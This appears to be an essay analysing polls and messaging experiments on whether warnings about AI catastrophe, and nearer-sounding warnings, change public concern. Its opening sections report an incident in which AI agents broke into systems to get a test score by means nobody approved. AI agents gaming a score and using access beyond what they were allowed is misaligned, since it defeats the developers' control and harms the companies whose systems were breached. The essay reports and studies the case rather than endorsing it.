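These agents pursued a test score by means nobody approved. The goal was trivial, but that is not very reassuring, because the worry about losing control is that an AI system will pursue some goal in this way.

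The main disagreement is about safeguards. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that shows what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". Someone can agree with that and still expect fewer such incidents because they think companies will fix their safeguards, while anyone who expects agents to improve faster than the safeguards will expect worse ones. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, took the more pessimistic view in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the break-in "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

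Readers may also distrust the people telling them about it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. METR took no payment from OpenAI, which makes it a better source for a campaigner to cite. But it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also had so many records to examine that they left much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

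### Did opinion change after the break-in?

The best before-and-after comparison shows no increase in concern. In a poll that Quinnipiac University published in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In its September poll, after OpenAI had disclosed the incident and published its report, 53% did.

If each poll had 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that change would be about four points. The true change could then be anything from a fall of six points to a rise of two, so a large increase is unlikely. The September poll also followed other public warnings about rogue AI agents, so even a clear increase would have been hard to attribute to this incident.

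However, people's views on AI in daily life don't show how worried they are about catastrophe, since someone can be terrified of what AI will do in 2035 and still find it useful for writing emails. Quinnipiac University also found in September that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison.

Other polls have similar gaps. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The July break-in was close to that, but the poll has no earlier reading, so it can't show whether news of the break-in contributed to the worry. Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in late June, just before the break-in, and found that about half were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew could repeat that question to measure any change,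 but it isn't about catastrophe either.

When YouGov asked Americans directly about AI ending humanity in 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has since risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but has hardly changed among conservatives. The polls are three years apart, and too much happened in that time to attribute the rise to one incident.

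The break-in does not seem to have made AI agents most people's main fear. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. A campaigner might therefore find it easier to start from criminals who use AI to hack, but that example leads more naturally to a catastrophe that people cause deliberately than to one caused by losing control of AI.

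### Do warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics have long argued that talk about extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people recruited online: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Three groups of participants saw five headlines each, with short introductory texts, and a control group saw none. One group's headlines were all about catastrophe, another's about present harms and the third's about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the three groups.

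Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The published figures for a similar question imply a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so the effect was roughly 0.2 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect of a climate message. On a ten-point scale in June, ratings rose by 0.31 points, which might have been due to chance.

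The table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of *present* harms. If catastrophe distracts people, these figures should be negative.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Reliable after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | no |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | no |
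| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | no |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | no |
| Impact if they happen | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | almost |
| Impact if they happen | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | no |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, enough for a few to look significant by chance.

Only one of the seven figures is negative, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June result implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.40, which makes a fall like the one in May unlikely. The difference may be due to chance or to the design, since each person rated one statement about present harms in May but all of them in June. The experiments are good evidence that reading about catastrophe does not make people care much less about present harms, at least during the few minutes of the survey.

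Advocates of linking want people who read about a present harm to worry more about catastrophe, but the article doesn't estimate this reverse effect. Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, a method that groups questions people tend to answer alike, and found that questions about catastrophe and questions about present harms fell into separate groups. People evidently think of the two as different problems, so campaigners can't count on readers to make the connection themselves.

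The clearest rise was also in beliefs about what AI is capable of, which is different from how near a catastrophe feels. A person can think that AI could end humanity and also think that it almost certainly won't. The original question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this mixed several ideas and later asked separately about likelihood within ten years.

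To test the effect of the link itself, researchers would need to compare messages with the same facts. One group could read about the Hugging Face break-in and then, as a separate item, about the risk of losing control of AI. Another could read the same two items plus a sentence explaining why the first makes the second more likely. Any difference between the groups would come from that explanation. Comparing the linked message with one about catastrophe alone would not isolate the link's effect, because the linked message would also include the alarming news of the break-in.

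### Do people have a limited amount of worry?

The fear of distraction is based on the psychologist Elke Weber's theory of a "finite pool of worry". In this theory, people have limited emotional resources for worry, so worrying more about one threat leaves less for others. If that is right, a message about both present harms and catastrophe might only divide the same worry between them.

Some evidence fits the theory. Reynolds (2021) notes that fewer Americans reported concern about climate change after the 2008 financial crisis. A team led by Oleg Smirnov at Stony Brook University analysed tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021, according to WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022). According to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022), these tweets became less negative and expressed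 less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose.

Neither finding measures a pool of worry very directly. A recession can make people doubt that they can afford climate policy, and so play down climate change. The tone of tweets may change because different people are tweeting.

Studies that asked people about their worries during the pandemic are less favourable to the theory. In *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber (2020), found that as people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about them. The later journal article, *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, acknowledges that the theory had lacked conclusive evidence. Reynolds describes another study that found the pandemic had not reduced fear about climate change.

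Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought after reading headlines, not how institutions divide their attention. A parliamentary committee that spends six of its ten days of hearings on extinction has four left for everything else, however worried its members are about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

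### Should campaigners link the two?

People who favour linking present-day AI harms to catastrophe think it can unite groups that now compete. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price replies to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. Price asks why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them.

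The public may already link present-day AI harms to catastrophe. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. At least six in ten must therefore hold both views. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, so respondents weren't simply agreeing with everything.

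That is encouraging for a coalition, but it weakens the case for a linking message. If most people already want action on both, campaigners can ask for both without arguing that one leads to the other, which many readers might reject.

Critics worry that catastrophe will dominate any campaign that also covers present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy countries of trying to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", particularly in the global South. It also cites a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. Linking the two could worsen this neglect by treating present victims as illustrations of a future catastrophe. A woman who loses a loan because of a faulty algorithm needs the decision reversed, whether or not her case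 is relevant to human extinction.

Critics often underestimate how hard it is to show that talk of extinction has already diverted attention from present harms. One version of their argument is that such talk increases excitement about AI and investment in it, which distracts from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) objects that the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk had increased investment, critics would still have to show that the money made companies or governments neglect present harms.

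People whose main concern is catastrophe also have reason to hesitate before linking it to present-day harms. If they present losing control of AI as a larger version of biased software, readers may conclude that fairness audits will prevent it. Some remedies would help with both problems, such as requiring companies to report incidents and let outsiders test their models. But limiting how powerful models can become would not help someone an existing model has treated unfairly.

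This objection applies less to the Hugging Face break-in than to most examples, because both the break-in and the feared catastrophe involve AI agents acting against their developers' intentions. But the break-in is less useful to a campaigner trying to build the wider coalition. The victims were two technology companies, and people worried about biased lending or lost jobs have no particular reason to care what happened to them.

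## Do these messages make the risk feel nearer at all?

Messages that describe a risk as near usually make it feel nearer, but the effect is often small. It is least reliable for how close the risk feels in time. Even when people feel closer to a risk, their views on policy may stay the same.

An experiment shows that nearness did not help only if readers felt closer to the risk after a near message and were still no more concerned. If they felt no closer, the experiment hasn't tested whether nearness matters. In the climate research, it is often unclear which happened. Keller and colleagues found 31 experiments that compared near impacts with distant ones, and in eight of them the researchers did not measure afterwards whether the messages had changed how distant or abstract climate change seemed.

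### How much do messages change felt distance?

Results varied widely among the experiments with a manipulation check. The table shows some examples from Keller and colleagues' review, with effects converted to *d* where necessary. Positive numbers mean climate change felt nearer after the near version than after the distant one.

| Researchers | People | Material | Change in felt nearness (*d*) |
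|---|---|---|---|
| Loy and Spence | 508 British residents | texts about near or distant places and people | place 0.87, social 0.47 |
| Jones, Hine and Marks | 333 Australians | videos, near or distant in all four ways | social 0.46, place 0.35, likelihood 0.29, time 0.20 (not reliable) |
| Duan, Takahashi and Zwickle | 450 Americans | concrete or abstract images | place 0.30, no clear change in the others |
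| Chu and Yang | 1,282 Americans | texts about near or distant places | place 0.13, social 0.11, no clear change in the others |

The largest experiment had the smallest effects. Part of Loy and Spence's 0.87 may come from people repeating what they had just read about impacts on their own country, rather than feeling that climate change is closer.

People's sense of distance in time seems harder to change. Jones's and Duan's teams tried to change all four kinds of distance, and neither clearly succeeded with time. Guillard, Fleury-Bahi and Navarro showed videos to 286 people in France, who then felt that climate change was nearer in place and more likely, but not nearer on a combined measure of time and social distance. But in Kim and Ahn's pretest with American and South Korean students, impacts happening now felt nearer in time than future ones by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

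Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, looked for ways to make people feel closer to climate change and for paths from that feeling to action. They found that presenting climate change as closer in time or socially had inconsistent effects on how distant it felt. In messages about AI catastrophe, phrases like "within three years" and "you and your family" are attempts to change the same two kinds of distance.

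Messages about nearby events do not always make a risk feel nearer. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* (2025) describes an experiment on 472 Texans, who all read that climate change was making extreme weather more frequent and severe. One group read nothing else. Another also read about Hurricane Imelda, which hit Texas in 2019, and a third also read about Cyclone Idai, which hit Africa the same year. The three groups did not differ reliably in how distant climate change felt, how risky it seemed, which policies they supported or what they intended to do about it.

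Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had excluded 305 people who failed attention checks. But with about 157 people in each group, the experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect as small as Chu and Yang's. The researchers also asked about distance only after questions on risk, behaviour and policy, and the effect of a single hurricane example may have faded by then.

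The local message did not make climate change feel closer to Texans. Those who felt closer to it did see more risk, intend to do more and support more policies, so a survey alone would have suggested that campaigners should make it feel closer.

### Relating the harm to people's own lives

Langlais and colleagues developed a new method because earlier messages had often failed to make climate change feel nearer. They told 349 French students about either its immediate or its distant consequences. They also had some of the students relate those consequences to their own direct experiences, to accentuate the nearness or distance.

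The immediate consequences made climate change feel closer only to students who related them to their own lives. Those students also saw more risk, reacted more emotionally and were more willing to help limit climate change. Langlais and colleagues attribute these increases to climate change feeling closer.

That may be right, but remembering a frightening heatwave could first stir up emotion, which could then make climate change feel closer, as it did with the embarrassing moments that Van Boven's students described. The exercise may also have made climate change feel more distant to the comparison group, because students who tried to relate a distant consequence to their own experience may have realized that they had never experienced anything like it. And if the researchers split the students evenly into four groups of about 87, they would reliably have detected only effects above about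 0.42, so the immediate consequences may have had a smaller effect without the exercise that the study missed.

A second experiment by the Texas study's team compared reading about a local disaster with recalling one's own anxiety about climate change. Of 414 Texans, some read about the Smokehouse Creek fire, which had burned in Texas two months earlier. Others wrote about a time when climate change had made them anxious, and a control group wrote about their evening routine. Those who wrote about their own anxiety were then the most anxious about climate change, followed by those who read about the fire.

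People who have just described being anxious can be expected to report more anxiety. The researchers also did not measure felt distance this time, and no group read about a faraway fire, so the extra anxiety after the local story may have come from reading about any fire. Still, both teams found larger effects when people recalled their own memories than when they were given information about nearby events.

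Campaigners can't easily use this method for AI catastrophe, because nobody remembers one. People remember using AI, but someone who remembers a chatbot making up a restaurant may conclude that AI is too incompetent to be dangerous.

### What if the risk feels closer and nothing else changes?

The Maldives felt closer to people who saw them on a zoomed-out map, but support did not increase. This map task, from *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?* (Schuldt, Rickard and Yang, 2018), is the clearest example of reduced distance failing to increase support. It was designed to avoid a problem with most local messages, which change the harm along with the place, as when a flood in Rome is replaced with a different flood in Cardiff. In the map task, everyone considered the same islands and the same threat, and only the islands' apparent distance varied.

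In the second of two experiments, participants who saw the Maldives as relatively near also used more concrete language to summarize a video about the dangers the islands face from climate change. But they were no more supportive of climate policy.

The experiment makes a large benefit from near messages unlikely, but it could have missed a small one. Maiella and colleagues list its sample as 251 people, who answered 12 questions about policy. With about 125 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.25 standard deviations either way.

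The task also changed a kind of distance that may not matter much. An American who thinks the Maldives are 6,000 miles away instead of 9,000 has no more reason to fear for their own home. The islanders are still strangers, and the sea is not rising any sooner. The experiment is good evidence that geographic closeness is not enough, but it doesn't show what would happen if people felt in danger themselves.

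Researchers later repeated the task with 415 students in Singapore. The islands again seemed closer, but the students did not describe the threat more concretely. In one of the two groups, liberals became more supportive of climate policy when the islands seemed near, but in the other they did not.

Other experiments have had different combinations of results:

| | Intentions or policy support rose | Neither rose |
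|---|---|---|
| Climate change, or a place it threatens, felt closer | Jones's videos; Langlais's personal experiences | Schuldt's map of the Maldives |
| No clear change in felt distance | Sinclair's imagined bad future | the hurricane text in Texas |

Only the experiments in the top row can show whether people respond to feeling closer to the risk, and their results conflict. The two that found a benefit changed more than distance. Jones's near and distant videos described different impacts, and the students in Langlais's study thought about their own lives. Schuldt's team changed distance alone and found no benefit, which suggests that something else in the other messages may have helped.

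The Texas result is evidence against using that particular text, but not against the idea that people would care more if climate change felt closer. Van Valkengoed and colleagues counted 25 of 30 experiments that did not increase climate action. That count addresses the campaigner's question of whether such messages work, but some of the 25 may have failed because the messages did not make climate change feel any closer.

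### When is there no room to feel nearer?

A ceiling effect can make a message look less effective than it was. Suppose 60 of 100 readers rate a risk as 5 out of 5 for closeness before they see a message, and the other 40 rate it 3. If the message raises those 40 ratings by half a point each, the average rises by only 0.2, even though the message worked on everyone whose rating could rise. If low numbers on the scale mean "near", the same problem is called a floor effect.

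The Texas researchers suggest a floor effect as one reason for their result, since 74.4% of participants scored 3 or closer on a five-point scale of distance. But 3 is the middle of that scale, and the average score was 2.47 with a standard deviation of 0.87. The average participant could therefore have moved about 1.7 standard deviations nearer before reaching 1, the nearest score.

A better explanation is that the message contained little new information. Nearly 45% of participants had personally experienced a hurricane, and they already knew that hurricanes hit Texas before they read about Imelda. People can be well short of the end of a scale and still learn nothing new from a message.

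The same problem could affect messages about when advanced AI will arrive. In the invented example below, five people read that it will arrive in 2032. The first four move their forecasts halfway towards that date, and the fifth now accepts that it might come by 2060.

| Forecast before reading | Forecast after reading |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 2030 |
| 2030 | 2031 |
| 2032 | 2032 |
| 2052 | 2042 |
| never | 2060 |

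Four of the five changed their forecasts, and for two of them the "near" date made advanced AI seem further away. The median forecast is 2032 both times, so a manipulation check based only on the median would show no change.

### How soon do people already expect advanced AI?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ so much between surveys that the same date could sound early to one survey's respondents and late to another's. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports on the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults, whose median forecast in mid-2023 was that artificial general intelligence was two years away. Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed Swedes a year later, and 71.6% of those who answered the question thought that AI would *never* do every kind of job as well as people.

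"Within three years" would have sounded later than expected to someone who thought general AI would arrive by 2025. Most of the Swedes had no date in mind, so any date would have been new to them, though they might not have believed it.

The gap may be due more to the different questions than to the different countries. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that the AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at all *tasks*, but 2116 for machines that can take over all *occupations*. The Swedish question was about jobs, which the team acknowledges may have made respondents more sceptical.

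In the more recent survey by Karger and colleagues, the public put the chance of AI surpassing people at most tasks by the end of 2030 at only 18.1%. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 median forecast that "general intelligence" was two years away, unless many people take the term to mean something much more modest. If they do, they may tell a campaigner who warns that it is coming by 2029 that it is already here.

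These starting expectations suggest another reason why Menon and Zhang's 2026 text did not change when people expected automation. Readers may have found the date too early to believe, or it may have been roughly what they already expected. In the first case, people who started out expecting automation late should have ignored the text, while in the second they should have moved towards 2026. Researchers could test this by asking for a forecast before the message as well as after it.

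Policy support can also have a ceiling, depending on the policy. In the AIMS survey, 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, which leaves more than a third to persuade. A message has much less room to raise support for independent safety standards, which 86% backed in the Quinnipiac University poll.

### Expecting the technology without the catastrophe

The Swedish survey asked separately about AI that can do all jobs and about superintelligent machines beyond human control.

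| When Swedes expect it | AI that does all jobs as well as humans | Superintelligence beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| In 11 to 20 years | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

Of the people who gave a date, 46% expected AI to match humans at every job within ten years, but only 28% expected uncontrollable superintelligence that soon. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence ever to arrive than expected AI ever to match humans at every job. These answers don't contradict each other, because AI could become able to outwit governments before it can do every human job, such as fitting kitchens.

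Swedes who expected human-level AI sooner also tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence sooner (a correlation of 0.70). If people infer the second from the first, campaigners might be able to make the danger feel nearer by making the technology feel nearer. However, those who expected superintelligence sooner also tended to expect medical breakthroughs sooner (0.42), so part of the link may be that some people expect everything to happen fast. The correlation also leaves out everyone who answered "never".

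Between 2021 and 2023, Americans similarly came to expect sentient AI sooner and to feel more threatened by AI. But ChatGPT came out between the 2021 and 2023 surveys and could have caused both changes.

An earlier date for advanced AI may even be good news to many people. Fors Connolly and colleagues grouped respondents by their pattern of answers, and the largest group, 47% of the sample, were optimists. About 96% of these optimists expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, and only 11% expected superintelligence to escape human control. If a campaigner convinced them that advanced AI was three years away, most would have more reason to look forward to medical breakthroughs than to fear for their lives.

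## When and why might a near message backfire?

There is little evidence that near messages backfire, meaning that they move people's beliefs or policy views in the opposite direction to the one the writer intended. In the best-known climate example, the story that backfired was about distant victims.

Psychologists have two main explanations for why a warning might backfire. One is identity-protective cognition, in which people resist evidence that would put them at odds with a group they belong to. The other is solution aversion, in which people doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedies.

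### What counts as a backfire?

In this invented example, support for a law starts at 70 out of 100 among Democrats and 50 among Republicans, a gap of 20 points.

| Effect of the message | Democrats | Republicans | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire among Republicans | +4 | −4 | 28 |
| No effect on Republicans | +4 | 0 | 24 |
| Smaller effect on Republicans | +4 | +2 | 22 |

The gap between the parties widens in every row, so a report that a message "polarized" its readers could describe any of them. The campaigner loses Republican support only in the top row, and in the bottom row both parties move in the direction the campaigner wants.

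Small experiments often can't distinguish the three. With 100 Republicans in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error is about seven points either way, which is larger than any of these effects.

### Protecting an identity

Suppose a man in a conservative town decides that climate change is an emergency. His opinion won't affect the climate, but he may lose friends over it. The Cultural Cognition Project, which publishes research by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and others, argues that it is therefore rational for individuals to match their peers' views on such issues, even if the result is bad for everyone.

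On this account, being good at reasoning can make matters worse, because it helps people defend their group's position. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this with a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, as did 107 of the 128 who did not. The raw counts are misleading, because 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users. Other participants saw the same numbers as crime figures for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns.

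People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so they disagreed with each other more than people who were weaker with numbers did. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) had similarly found that Americans who knew the most science were the most divided over climate change.

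More direct evidence comes from an Australian experiment cited in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024). Conservatives prompted to think about their political identity believed less in human-caused climate change and were less likely to support climate policies than conservatives who weren't.

### Disliking the remedy

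In one of the four studies in *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014), people read the same statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, together with one of two proposed remedies. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it was a free-market remedy, such as new green technology, 55% did.

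Liberals can also play down a problem when they dislike the proposed solution. In one study, supporters of gun control were more inclined to minimize violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

Campbell told VICE News that the effect is "about ideology not about party membership". The climate experiment can't fully separate the two, because a carbon tax is also a Democratic policy. A Republican who reads about one may infer that the whole text comes from the other side. The two explanations do make different predictions about changes to a warning about AI:

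| Change to the warning | If people protect an identity | If people dislike the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A Republican senator gives it instead of a Democratic one | Republicans believe it more | no change |
| It calls for more safety research instead of a pause in development | no change, unless one party is known for wanting a pause | opponents of a pause believe it more |
| It gives an earlier date | no change, unless one party is known for expecting early dates | opponents of drastic measures believe it less |

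The last row gives the main reason to think that nearness itself could backfire. If catastrophe is 30 years away, governments can regulate gradually, but if it is three years away, they may have to stop AI development almost at once. Someone who would accept gradual regulation might find it easier to doubt the date than to accept such a sudden stop. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Farmers in New York, Georgia and France

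For *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, Hart and Nisbet (2012) recruited 240 adults at a mall in rural New York State. A third of them read nothing. The others read a mock news story about how climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus to people who work outdoors. The story had photographs of eight at-risk farmers, who were said to live in the readers' own part of New York, in Georgia or in France, depending on the version. The faces were the same in every version, and only the names and places changed.

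Participants then rated their support for regulating and taxing companies that emit a lot of greenhouse gas. On average, neither version changed it. But the published coefficients imply roughly the following differences from people who read nothing, in standard deviations:

| Readers | Local farmers | Distant farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Independents | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Republicans | −0.1 | −0.4 |

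Hart and Nisbet conclude that the distant story backfired among Republicans, while the local one had no effect on them. They had predicted this because they expected that Republicans would look for reasons to dismiss the story and that the victims' distance would give them one. Republicans did identify less with the distant farmers than with the local ones, but by the same coefficients, this accounts for only about a quarter of the difference between −0.1 and −0.4.

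The experiment gives climate campaigners no reason to avoid near messages, though it is often cited as a warning to them. If anything, the results favour near messages. The experiment is small, with about 80 people per version, and its sample leaned Democratic. The margin of error on each Republican figure is around 0.35, so the difference between the two stories could easily be chance.

### Could distrust explain the same results?

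The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that such patterns don't prove that anyone is protecting an identity. People who only want the truth will also react differently to a message if some trust its source more than others do.

Suppose three readers each think a danger has a 40% chance of being real, and then hear a scientist say it is real. The readers differ only in how they think the scientist behaves.

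| The reader thinks the scientist is | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| alarmist whatever the facts | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| inclined to mislead | 50% | 75% | 31% |

All three reason correctly from their beliefs about the scientist, but the third still ends up less convinced than before. If Republicans distrust climate scientists more than Democrats do, a warning will divide the parties even if nobody cares about fitting in.

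Prior beliefs can have the same effect without any distrust. Someone with good reason to think handgun bans reduce crime will check the sums more carefully when a table seems to show the opposite, just as you would recheck a bill that was twice what you expected.

To show that a motive matters, researchers have to assign it at random, which they can't easily do with party membership. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, varied self-interest instead. Some Americans could keep $20 intended for fighting climate change, while others could only divide it between two climate charities. Everyone then guessed how many of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of warming, and could earn money for accuracy.

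About 41% of the people offered the money took it, which gave them a reason to decide that the science was shaky. But people offered the money guessed that there were 33 doubting scientists on average, while the others guessed 36. The difference could be chance, and it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. People offered the money were also no more likely to choose a video that played down climate change (50% against 51%).

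This counts somewhat against the idea, shared by identity-protective cognition and solution aversion, that people readily adjust their view of the facts to suit what they want to do. It doesn't refute identity-protective cognition, because $20 is a weaker motive than keeping one's friends.

### How rare is backfire?

Much of the worry about backfire began with a 2010 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for more cases in five experiments with more than 10,100 participants. They corrected misleading claims on 52 issues, and none of the corrections backfired.

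Corrections usually worked even on people with a political reason to reject them. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Wood and Porter had found one backfire, on Iraqi weapons, in an earlier draft covering 36 issues (Poynter, 2016).

A correction is easier to accept than a warning about AI, though, because it concerns a settled fact, such as whether Iraq had certain weapons in 2003. Experts still dispute forecasts that AI will escape human control. Wood and Porter also measured factual beliefs, while Hart and Nisbet measured policy support, and a person can accept a fact and still become more hostile to a tax.

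In the pooled climate experiments, which do include attitudes to policy, messages had similarly small positive effects on liberals and conservatives. This is consistent with Wood and Porter's results.

### Liberals and conservatives in 60 countries

Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues reanalysed the large climate tournament by political ideology, using 51,224 people in 60 countries. They counted people as liberal or conservative according to which half of their own country's sample they fell in, so many of the "conservatives" were fairly moderate. The task designed to make climate change feel closer had these results:

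| Outcome | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change and its seriousness | up | up |
| Support for climate policies | up | no clear change |
| Pages completed to plant trees | down | down |

So the task did not backfire on conservatives' beliefs. When Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues compared the political groups directly, they found no reliable difference in how the task affected policy support, although the middle row appears to show one.

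The study found such a difference for the "doom and gloom" text, which lowered conservatives' support for climate policies. If the effect is real, it is a true backfire. But the study included 11 such comparisons, and the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 30% even if no message affected the two groups differently.

The evidence from tree planting is stronger. Without any message, conservatives completed about as many pages as liberals (5.09 against 5.02 out of 8), although they believed less in climate change. Eight of the 11 tasks reduced the number of pages completed among conservatives, compared with four among liberals. Six tasks reduced conservatives' effort reliably more than liberals', even after the researchers adjusted for the time people had spent.

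Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that conservatives plant trees for their own reasons, such as keeping nature pure, and plant fewer when someone presents it as a way to fight climate change. That would fit either identity protection or solution aversion. Long tasks may also have annoyed people who care less about the subject. Nearness is unlikely to be the cause, because the eight tasks included messages about successful protests and about other people's opinions.

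### Does AI divide people by party?

Identity-protective cognition occurs only on issues where each side knows what its members are supposed to think. AI does not yet seem to be such an issue in the United States. In a June 2025 survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

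Most Democrats and Republicans also support some strict rules on AI. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports a poll in which 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted AI systems to have an off switch, and 84% and 83% agreed that companies should not build AI they can't control. In an October 2026 poll described by Ortutay and Sanders, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and few thought either party was better at handling it.

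There are signs that this could change. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but that Republicans have since come to view them more favourably and Democrats much less favourably. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down. Hart and Nisbet note that party leaders tend to divide first and voters then follow their cues, and climate change became more partisan in that way.

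For now, a near message about AI catastrophe faces less political resistance than one about climate change. Campaigners could lose that advantage if they make the warning sound partisan.

### Would a different remedy change belief in the risk?

Americans disagree more about some remedies for AI risk than about the danger. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 voters, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. If solution aversion applies to AI, a warning that ends by calling for a treaty should make some Republicans doubt the warning.

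Licensing might put off Democrats instead, at least under the current administration. The Next Web (2026) cites a March 2025 survey in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. A Democrat who wants strict rules may still dislike President Trump's officials deciding which models a company can release.

People who accept that AI is dangerous may still oppose a pause because they fear falling behind China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. If half of all respondents rejected slowing down, at least 13% (63 + 50 − 100) must have done so while accepting the danger. This fits poorly with solution aversion, although the poll can't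 show whether others deny the risk because they dislike slowing down.

No published experiment appears to have varied the remedy in a warning about AI and then measured belief in the risk. It would be cheap to run. Each group would read the same warning about catastrophe, followed by a call for a pause, licensing, a treaty or nothing at all, and then say how likely the catastrophe is. The gap that Campbell and Kay found between 22% and 55% is equivalent to about 0.7 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large among Republicans, researchers would need only

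2 × (2.8 / 0.7)² = 32

Republicans per version. An effect of 0.2 would take 392 per version, which is still a modest number for an online survey.

### Fear without a way to act

A warning may also backfire by frightening people who see nothing they can do about the danger. To ease their fear, they decide that the danger is exaggerated or avoid the subject. This can happen whatever their politics.

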